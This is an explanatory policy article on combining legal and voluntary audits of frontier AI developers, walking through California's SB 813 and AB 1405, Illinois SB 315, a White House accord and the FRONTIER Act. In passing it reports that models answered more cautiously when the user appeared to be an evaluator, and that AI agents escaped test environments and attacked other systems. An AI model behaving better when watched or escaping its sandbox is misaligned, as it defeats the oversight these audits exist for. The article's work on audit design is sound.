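# Combining statutory and voluntary certification of frontier AI systems through a shared audit

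## What a shared audit is and what it can share

Developers of advanced AI systems increasingly face two kinds of outside examination. A statutory assessment is required by law and checks whether the developer meets criteria that the law sets or adopts. A voluntary higher-tier certification shows that a company meets criteria stricter than the legal minimum. In both, outsiders test models, read internal documents and interview staff, and much of what they examine is likely to be the same. A shared audit is one audit whose inspection and evidence support two separate decisions, one under the law and one under the voluntary scheme.

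NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from a US federal agency, cites a public comment proposing a "baseline plus" approach, in which all models meet a common standard and higher-risk models take on further obligations. That upper tier is still mandatory, whereas a voluntary certificate depends on customers, insurers or investors wanting it. Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warned that nobody invests in certification without signs of such demand. The group, drawn from academia, business and civil society, also recommended work on "enabling joint certifications". Legislatures have since begun to supply the compulsory part. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations", which are private assessors of AI risk, and another creating a registry of evaluators,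 according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### From audit to certificate

Certification terms predate AI, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines most of them. Suppose an invented developer, Ashdown, wants a certificate for the safeguards around its newest model. Ashdown picks a scheme, a set of rules specifying what the certifier will examine, the requirements the safeguards must meet and how to check them.

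The certifier then gathers facts. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. For example, an engineer might send the model 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it answers. Inspection checks something against detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, against general ones. A security specialist might judge whether the controls on Ashdown's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are good enough. An audit is the wider process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to find out how far Ashdown fulfils requirements that the scheme stated beforehand. It can draw on both tests and inspections.

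Before a certificate can be issued, someone has to review whether the audit's fact-finding was suitable and adequate, and then decide whether Ashdown has shown that it meets the requirements. If the decision is positive, the certifier issues a statement of conformity, which is called certification when it comes from an independent third party. The certifier then carries out surveillance, repeating some of its checks to keep the certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if Ashdown falls short. Surveillance is especially important in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models, filters and the tools that a model can use.

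Accreditation is a formal finding by an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada, that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated scope. Designation is a government's decision to let a body carry out assessments that have legal effect. A certifier can be accredited without being designated. Customers may still value its certificates, but the certificates do not fulfil a legal duty unless a law gives them that effect.

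Who does the checking also matters. When Ashdown's own staff test the model and publish the result, the assessment is first-party and their published statement is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does it on Ashdown's behalf and under its control. A bank that examines the model before buying it makes a second-party assessment, because it has an interest as a user. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) predicts that outside assessors will reduce conflicts of interest and widen the expertise available, but adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remain very hard to build.

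Formal independence may not be enough to keep an auditor impartial. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both laws signed in September, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can pose a conflict of interest. A shared audit probably makes this problem worse, because an auditor that sells a company both assessments could lose more business by displeasing it.

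Finally, certificates differ in what they cover. A management-system certificate, such as one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what happens after an incident. A product certificate covers a particular system. Ashdown could have excellent procedures and still ship a model with a serious weakness, or it could be a careless organisation with one well-guarded model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an auditor's mistake of treating a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. Their examples include an audit of a company's flagship product that misses a riskier internal model.

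### Three things to share, two to keep apart

The most direct saving comes from sharing the inspection, in the everyday sense of the whole fact-finding stage. One team visits Ashdown, runs the tests, interviews the staff and records its findings in two files. The team has to know both sets of requirements before it starts. If the law requires a sample of ten incident reports and the scheme requires thirty, the team draws thirty.

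The two schemes can share approval of the auditor even where they don't share audits. An auditor might be accredited once, with the government accepting that accreditation as grounds for designation and the voluntary scheme accepting it as grounds for admission. This saves Ashdown nothing directly, but more auditors can afford to enter the market, and each can work under both schemes. But accreditation bodies differ in where they get their authority. ISO/IEC list governments, contracts, market acceptance and the owners of private schemes among the possible sources, and a regulator has little reason to trust an accreditation backed only by a scheme owner.

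The loosest arrangement is evidence reuse, in which a report or test made for one scheme is accepted as proof under another. The audits can take place months apart, with different auditors. The second auditor has to check the evidence's scope, date and depth. A test of Ashdown's public chatbot proves little about a version with extra tools for business customers, and a test from before the last update may not apply to the current system. Depth is harder to judge from a report, because "no dangerous capability found" can follow three days of testing or three months.

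The two sets of criteria and the two decisions have to stay separate. Suppose the model answers 15 of the 500 cyberattack requests, or 3%. If the law allows up to 5% and the voluntary scheme up to 1%, the same test supports a pass under the law and a failure under the scheme. Merging the criteria would either lower the scheme's limit to the legal one, so that its certificate showed buyers only that Ashdown obeys the law, or bind every developer to a private body's stricter limit that no legislature chose.

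Merging the statutory and voluntary decisions causes other problems. A company that fails the higher, voluntary tier has not broken the law, and few companies would apply if failing it counted as a breach. A private certifier with fees at stake also should not settle a company's legal position merely by issuing its own certificate. Some laws do link the two decisions through a presumption of conformity, under which a company that holds a named certificate is treated as meeting a legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The certificate's legal effect still comes from the law, and the authorities can contest the presumption.

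### Scarce auditors and sensitive access

The case for sharing is stronger in frontier AI than in most industries. Brundage and colleagues use the term for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Few people can audit such systems. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported in November that there are not enough people with the right skills to staff the regime that a pending Massachusetts bill envisages, with annual compliance audits and separate evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets the bar higher still. An audit team needs expertise that mirrors the development team role for role, he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

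An article in Tech Policy Press argues that competition for qualified auditors can also make audits slower and more expensive, and that policymakers cannot assume there will be capacity for either regulated or voluntary audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months costs about $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Large developers can afford two such audits, but the auditors' time is a tighter constraint than the money.

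Access is also scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers get days instead of weeks before a release, and that researchers often share a single access point with a cap on use. Very few people get closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A second team of six for a second scheme would double the number of outsiders with this level of access.

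Companies have reasons to resist deep access, since it exposes trade secrets and model weights to leaks and theft. Auditors also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly. A developer that sees an auditor's private test questions could train its next model on them and spoil the test. One shared inspection therefore has an advantage over two separate ones, because it exposes weights and questions only once. The advantage of reusing evidence is less clear, because reuse avoids a second round of access to the model but lets more people see sensitive reports. An auditor that serves several rival developers may also carry information between them.

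### What sharing saves, and what it can miss

In an invented example, a law requires 60 checks and a voluntary scheme requires 90, with 45 common to both. Separate audits would involve 60 + 90 = 150 checks. A shared audit would do the common checks only once, so it would involve 60 + 90 − 45 = 105, a saving of 30%. The maximum saving would be 40%, if the voluntary scheme included all 60 legal checks. Sharing set-up work increases the saving. If arranging secure access takes as much work as 30 checks each time, separate audits would take the work of 210 checks and a shared audit 135, a saving of about 36%.

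A shared audit saves work by checking the common part once instead of twice, which makes flaws there more likely to be missed. Suppose that each audit misses a given flaw with probability 0.2. If two auditors check the common part separately and err independently, both miss a flaw there with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Out of 100 such flaws, a single shared audit would therefore miss 20 on average, compared with 4 for two separate audits. This affects only the 45 common checks, since everything else is checked once under either arrangement, but these are likely to include the matters that lawmakers and scheme owners both thought important.

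Real auditors make correlated errors because they come from the same small pool, read documents that the same company prepared and often use the same published tests. The model itself can also cause shared errors. Krywko describes an August 2026 finding by the research lab Transluce that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. If a model behaves better for anyone who looks like an evaluator, a second evaluator will catch little that the first missed.

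The correlation coefficient ρ measures how strongly the two auditors' misses are related. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the auditors always miss the same flaws. If each audit misses a flaw with probability *p*, both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.04 + 0.16ρ when *p* = 0.2. At ρ = 0.5, this probability is 0.12, so the two separate audits lose half of their advantage over the shared audit. At ρ = 1, they lose all of it, and the extra 45 checks do not make the flaw more likely to be caught.

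A shared audit can also use some of the effort it saves to check more thoroughly. Suppose a second team independently repeats 15 of the 45 common checks. The total rises to 120, still 20% below separate audits, and the miss probability for those 15 checks falls to 0.04. If flaws are spread evenly across the common checks, their average miss probability is about 0.15.

| Arrangement | Checks | Saving | Probability of missing a flaw in the common part |
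|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate audits, independent errors | 150 | none | 0.04 |
| Two separate audits, ρ = 0.5 | 150 | none | 0.12 |
| One shared audit | 105 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Shared audit, second team repeats 15 common checks | 120 | 20% | about 0.15 |
| Shared audit, second team repeats all 45 | 150 | none | 0.04 |

Repeating the most dangerous 15 would do better than the average suggests, and so would changing the method, because a second team that reruns the first team's tests will tend to repeat its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says of outside assessors in general that using a different methodology shows whether a safety conclusion holds up when tested another way. Brundage and colleagues want the most demanding audits to use several teams with "no shared dependencies".

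The depth a shared audit needs therefore depends on ρ, and agreement between auditors is a poor measure of ρ. Brundage and colleagues recommend tracking inter-rater reliability, meaning how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This helps to spot careless work, but two auditors with the same blind spot also agree. Estimating ρ would require counting how often both auditors missed known flaws that were either planted or discovered later.

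## California: legal compliance audits and a higher voluntary tier

In 2026 California came close to writing a shared audit into law. The June version of Senate Bill 813 would have created a legal minimum for AI systems, a stricter voluntary tier above it, and one category of audit covering both. The legislature removed the two tiers in August, and the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September consists mostly of rules about auditors. Some reports from August wrongly said the bill had failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an entry in the news outlet's bill tracker, lists the law as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

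### From regulatory markets to private certifiers

SB 813 draws on the idea that governments could license private companies to do some of the work of regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a "regulatory market", most fully in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). In their design, the government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a limit on how often some harm occurs, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which one. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods than a government agency could develop alone. The risk is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, so the government has to watch results closely and be ready to withdraw licences.

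Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary variant in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

SB 813, introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, was amended to propose a scheme much like Ball's. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, "malign persuasion" and models that act autonomously. Once designated, an organization would have certified AI models and applications, withdrawn certificates from those that fell short and reported to the legislature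 every year. A certificate would also have helped a developer in court, though the extent of that help varied between versions of the bill.

This scheme had only one tier. The certifier wrote the requirements and decided who met them, and developers it certified received the legal benefit. Without a separate legal minimum, a certificate could not show that a developer had exceeded one. A later version replaced the attorney general with a state commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The name has since appeared in an Ohio bill and a federal discussion draft.

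### The two tiers of June 2026

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June version of the bill. A commission of seven people from business, academia, civil society, labour and the accountancy profession would have written two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have set criteria for deciding whether an AI system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would have required a system to substantially exceed the minimum, incorporate emerging best practices and achieve demonstrable outcomes.

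The lower tier needed a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer obeys the law or its own published safety framework. The upper tier was closer to an adequacy assessment, which evaluates whether following the safety measures would reduce risk enough. The commission's criteria for the upper tier had to cover whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affected and the severity of the potential harm.

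The bill joined the tiers by defining a "covered audit" to include both an audit of compliance with state law and an assessment against an advanced standard. AB 1405, a companion bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was to create a registry for the auditors. The same auditor could therefore have worked on both tiers under one set of professional rules.

The committee called IVOs "super-auditors", which the state would designate for their expertise in judging whether systems exceeded the minimum. It wrote that the advanced standards were intended for IVOs, but the bill did not prohibit ordinary auditors from applying them, so the designation would have served more as a mark of quality than as an exclusive right.

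California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ashdown, the invented developer, promises in its framework to run a cybersecurity test before every release, and it has made ten releases in the past year. In one possible audit, an IVO asks for the test records and finds all ten, which satisfies the minimum standard. It then checks the same records against the advanced standard and sees that each test lasted a single afternoon. It repeats three of the tests over a week, and two of them reveal dangerous capabilities that Ashdown had missed. Ashdown passes the lower tier and fails the upper one on the basis of a single visit.

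Failing the upper tier would not have put Ashdown in breach of the law, because the bill ruled out liability based solely on failure to meet a standard. The two tiers would have shared an inspection but kept separate criteria and conclusions. The bill also required the commission to create a process for independent experts to submit advanced standards for evaluation, so an existing certification scheme could in principle have offered its own criteria as California's upper tier.

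The lower tier was the weak part of the design because almost nothing in state law required anyone to use it. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required third-party safety audits of the largest developers. An early version of SB 53 included an annual independent audit, but the legislature removed it. The committee found that, despite many attempts, California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported SB 813, accurately called the result a two-tiered voluntary framework, since a developer could have ignored both tiers until some other statute required an audit.

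Opponents concentrated on the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. It also complained that the bill was unclear about whether the standards would be advice or regulation in practice. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that a Californian definition of substantially exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules, and that developers might face conflicting "best practices". The committee agreed to some amendments in July, including the clause on reusing reports, but kept the commission and both tiers.

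### What the legislature enacted

On 24 August the legislature removed the commission and the two kinds of standard from the bill, then amended it again before passing it. The table compares the bill as amended in July with the law.

| Subject | Bill after the July amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| State body in charge | New seven-member commission | Existing Government Operations Agency |
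| Standards for AI systems | Minimum compliance and advanced safety standards | None, though working groups help to identify existing standards |
| Covered audit | Assessment against either kind of standard | Audit of the controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law |
| Expertise of an IVO | Judging whether systems substantially exceed the minimum | Assessing an AI system's risks and identifying metrics and methods for doing so |
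| Standards proposed by outside experts | Commission must have a process for evaluating them | No equivalent |
| Voluntary pilot programmes | Allowed | No equivalent |
| Reuse of similar reports | In a section on standards and auditors | In a section on designating IVOs |
| Duty to hire an auditor | No provision | Expressly none |
| Link to AB 1405 | SB 813 takes effect only if AB 1405 does | No such condition |

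The most important change is that the higher tier no longer describes the AI system. Under the June version, Ashdown could have told its customers that a model met a published state standard stricter than the law, but under the enacted version it can say only that the state considers its auditor good at assessing risk. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, so two IVOs could reach favourable conclusions about two models by measuring different things. A customer would have to read both methodologies to compare the models. IVOs must submit summaries of their methods to the agency and the legislature each year, which will help buyers, but much less than a common standard would.

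The lower tier survives mainly in AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and disclose the laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, but auditors must stay independent, assign teams with the necessary skills, follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist and keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can remove auditors that break the rules from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

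Registration will cover more audits than the legislature first planned. In 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 as covering only audits that a state statute required. The enacted definition has no such limit. If Ashdown voluntarily pays someone to check whether it has the controls it needs to comply with SB 53, that person apparently has to register. In a shared audit, a team that combines this check with a stricter voluntary assessment therefore has to obey AB 1405 for at least the compliance check. In practice the rules would probably govern the whole visit, since auditors can hardly be independent of Ashdown for only part of it.

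In another respect the definition became narrower. The text of 24 August covered audits of whether an AI system itself met minimum safety requirements, but the enacted text covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for compliance. An audit of this kind is closer to a management-system audit than to a product test. An engineer who sends a model 500 dangerous requests and counts how many it answers may not be conducting a covered AI audit, unless the test checks a control that the law requires.

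The relationship between registration and designation is also unclear. SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. A legal commentary on the website Mondaq therefore treats IVO status as a second tier on top of registration. But SB 813 also lets IVOs register without auditing compliance with state law. A small laboratory that specialises in biological risk might therefore become an IVO without ever doing compliance work, and it is unclear whether AB 1405 would then apply to it. The agency will have to settle this in its criteria.

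Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The day after signing them, however, Newsom signed SB 1119, which, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots. In the version before the Assembly in July, these audits were annual and the attorney general set the auditors' professional standards. If the final law kept that arrangement, a chatbot auditor could answer to both the attorney general and the Government Operations Agency. AB 1405 may not apply to these audits, though, because it exempts any audit required by a statute that became operative before AB 1405's own effective dates.

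### Using an existing audit report

SB 813 kept one provision aimed directly at reducing duplicate work. Where practicable, the agency must accept reports, assessments and audits prepared to satisfy "substantially similar requirements", but only if they also satisfy California's requirements.

Who can use this clause depends on its position in the law. In July it applied to a section that covered both standards for AI systems and criteria for auditors, so a developer could have offered an old report as evidence in an audit against a state standard. After the legislature deleted the standards, the section mostly covered the designation of IVOs. Read literally, the clause now benefits auditors. For example, an applicant that has already passed an accreditation body's competence assessment could submit the results instead of being assessed again.

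The Mondaq commentary reads the clause more generously. It describes a significant saving for organisations that already have audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, or SOC 2, an accountants' report on a company's controls. It also says that acceptance is not automatic and "requires a gap analysis", a comparison of what the old report established with the new requirements. The literal reading seems stronger, because the section imposes no duties on developers that the agency could reduce. Developers could still benefit indirectly, because applicants for designation have to describe their proposed methods, which could include accepting earlier reports under stated conditions. If the agency designated an IVO on that basis, a developer could submit an old report to it.

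Suppose that Ashdown received an audit report under ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2027 and hires an IVO in June 2028. The IVO's method contains 40 requirements. Its gap analysis might go as follows:

1. The IVO matches each requirement to the old report and finds counterparts for 28. The other 12 concern tests of the model itself, which a management-system audit doesn't normally include.
2. It checks the scope. The old audit covered Ashdown's public chatbot but not a more capable model that its researchers use internally. This removes 5 requirements, leaving 23.
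3. It checks the dates. Ashdown has since replaced its monitoring software and reorganised its security team, so 6 findings describe arrangements that no longer exist. That leaves 17.
4. It checks the depth. For 3 requirements the old auditor interviewed a manager but looked at no records, whereas the IVO's method requires a sample of records. That leaves 14.

The reports appeared to overlap by 70% at the first step, but the IVO can reuse findings for only 14 of its 40 requirements (35%) and has to do new work on the other 26. For those 14, it should reuse the earlier auditor's factual findings but reach its own verdict, because its criteria may be stricter.

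A gap analysis must also cover the old auditor. Under AB 1405, an auditor must not have interests that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and an individual who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months cannot take part. A report by someone who would have failed these tests is weak evidence, even if the work was legal at the time. The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including assessments they developed for the client. The firm that wrote Ashdown's old report may therefore be the wrong one to judge whether it is good enough. This would reduce the saving, since the original auditor could do the comparison fastest.

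Reports written under AB 1405 should be easier to reuse than older ones because a later reader can check their scope, date and depth. The auditor has to state the scope, provide the documentation behind the results, describe any gaps in evidence or access, and sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. However, the law deems a licensed accountant's report to meet these content requirements if the accountant follows the profession's own rules and addresses the required subject matter. It gives accountants similar treatment on independence. California is in effect accepting the profession's existing oversight as approval for a new task, although an accountant's report might then contain less of the detail that a gap analysis needs.

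It is unclear whether the IVO can reuse part of a report. The clause refers to reports that "satisfy the requirements", and Ashdown's old report satisfies only 14 of the 40. On a strict reading, the report doesn't qualify and the IVO has to start again. A more sensible rule would let the IVO combine the usable findings with new work, and nothing in the text clearly prevents the agency from adopting it.

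### Designation without a track record

The quality of the gap analysis depends on the organisation that performs it, and critics doubted that California would choose well. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to McNerney on 25 August to oppose the bill. It welcomed the previous day's removal of the commission and the standards, but called a state designation scheme premature and warned that California could diverge from international standards. It also objected to the weight that the bill gave to audits in lawsuits. It complained that applicants for IVO designation did not need accreditation, a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work or independently validated methods, even though customers and courts would treat a state designation as a sign of quality. The association wanted California to rely on established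 national and international accreditation instead.

The legislature's last amendments, made after the letter, partly addressed this. Applicants must now submit qualifications that demonstrate their competence and documents that let the agency verify the application. The agency must consider whether an IVO "meets" the criteria, rather than whether it is "capable of" meeting them, as in the earlier text. The amendments also added rules on independence and payment. They did not add any of the four requirements the association had listed, so its description of the statute is still accurate.

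Supporters' arguments predate this letter, and they are a stronger response to the broader charge that designation was premature than to the point about track records. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that SB 813 and AB 1405 would start to supply them. It also argued that a standing body could update its requirements faster than the legislature could amend a statute. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and how. On this view, waiting for accreditation to mature would let companies continue to "grade [their] own homework", as Bauer-Kahan put it.

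There is good reason not to require a track record in the statute, because a strict experience requirement would limit the market to the few organisations that already have access to frontier developers. Industry groups that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 described the AI auditing sector as "virtually non-existent". The case against requiring accreditation is weaker, because accreditation tests present competence and is open to newcomers, provided that an accreditation body offers a suitable scope. The agency could still include accreditation in its criteria wherever a relevant one exists, because SB 813 sets out what the agency must consider "at a minimum" and directs it to look at existing standards.

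### Earlier deadlines and a proposed mandate

The agency now has less time to write those criteria. On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It requires the agency to publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The agency must open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 requires. Secondary sources give different dates for the registry, and the Mondaq commentary gives both, but the order clearly sets the May date for IVOs and the December date for the registry.

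The order does not change the date when unregistered auditing becomes illegal, 1 January 2029, so registration will be optional for 13 months. Under the new sequence, the IVO criteria will appear seven months before the registry has to open. If the agency decides that only registered auditors can become IVOs, it may be unable to designate any until late 2027.

Newsom was responding to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to state law. The first would require large frontier developers to host IVOs inside their laboratories for periodic audits. The second would require independent verification, against standards that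 an IVO considered adequate, of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 already requires. The third would have IVOs verify that developers could shut their models down. The fourth would broaden the definition of the incidents that developers must report.

The agency met the deadline with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor's office released two days later. Its recommendations go beyond the order on the central question of who sets the standards. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the office says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their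 unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals for changing audits. The state could revoke the licences of IVOs that lack independence or expertise, and it would consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting them choose their own. A surcharge on audit fees would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing initiative. If the surcharge also applied to voluntary assessments, it would make the higher tier more expensive just as demand for it was beginning.

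These proposals are much closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market than SB 813 is, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. The government would define the goals, licensed private bodies would work out the methods, and every large developer would have to use one of those bodies. Assigning auditors to developers would depart from the original idea, which depends on private regulators competing for clients. It would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would also remove much of an auditor's commercial reason to develop better methods.

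The proposals would also change the role of IVOs from judging whether a system exceeds the law, as in the June bill, to checking whether developers meet it. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list mentions a voluntary tier above the new baseline. Lawmakers could restore one fairly easily by allowing an IVO to use its mandatory inspection as evidence for a stricter standard, much as it could have under the June bill. The voluntary tier would then sit above a real legal minimum, which SB 813 always lacked.

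The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and lawmakers can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, but any bill will probably go to his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

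## Illinois, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act: three audits of one developer

California has written rules for auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require an independent audit every year from 2028. Six companies made a looser commitment to outside audits in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. A bill in Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add a federal compliance audit for large developers and a continuing adequacy assessment for very large ones.

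Ashdown, the invented developer, could face all three audits. Suppose it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act. It earned $3 billion last year. Over the past three years, it earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development. Its chief executive has also signed the White House accord.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
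|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Voluntary promise | Bill | Bill |
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Six signatories | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
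| Subject | Compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and internal controls | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate |
| Frequency | Yearly | Not specified | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
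| Auditor | Competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | "Independent external auditor or evaluator" | As in Illinois | Federally licensed IVO |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Not specified | Materials, records, personnel and systems | The same, with tighter limits on security restrictions |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Not specified; reports go to a board committee | As in Illinois | As in Illinois, but the government gets the full report when the developer does |
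| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

### The Illinois audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

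The law leaves most choices about safety measures to the developer. Ashdown must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, secures model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The auditor reports whether Ashdown has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. If Ashdown sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, the auditor is not required to object.

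Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the act only requires the auditor to check compliance with one section, which deals mainly with the framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of internal risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section. The auditor will see some of the relevant evidence, because the framework has to describe how Ashdown identifies and responds to incidents, but the auditor does not strictly have to check whether Ashdown met the deadline.

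Illinois has no register or licence for these auditors. They must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few such standards exist. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from an advocacy group, calls the NIST framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, though ISO/IEC 42001 is another. Neither specifies how much testing of a frontier model is enough. Virginia may eventually go further than Illinois, as its legislature this year directed a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs.

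SB 315 can also make voluntary certification legally enforceable, though indirectly. Ashdown has to comply with its own framework, so if it promises there to hold a particular safety certificate, the auditor will check the promise and the attorney general can enforce it. This would make the promise more credible to customers. But failing the voluntary certification would then be a legal violation, so Ashdown's lawyers would probably advise against making the promise. Ashdown could still remove the promise from its framework before a difficult renewal, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

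The penalties are low for a company of this size. A developer that skips the audit pays at most $1 million the first time, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deep audit costs at least that much. Publicity is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the penalties are.

The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little history under the Illinois law to examine. Ashdown's existing Californian framework should help. Levi and colleagues also suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. If Ashdown held one in 2027, it could use much of that work to keep its promise under the accord.

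### The White House accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord along with OpenAI's president, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

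The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. The outside assessor has to judge "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is close to a compliance audit, because it measures the company against its own intentions, but the assessor cannot rely on records alone. If Ashdown intends its monitor to flag agents that try to leave their test environment, logs showing that the monitor ran every day might satisfy a compliance auditor. An evaluator working under the accord should stage some escape attempts and count how many the monitor flags.

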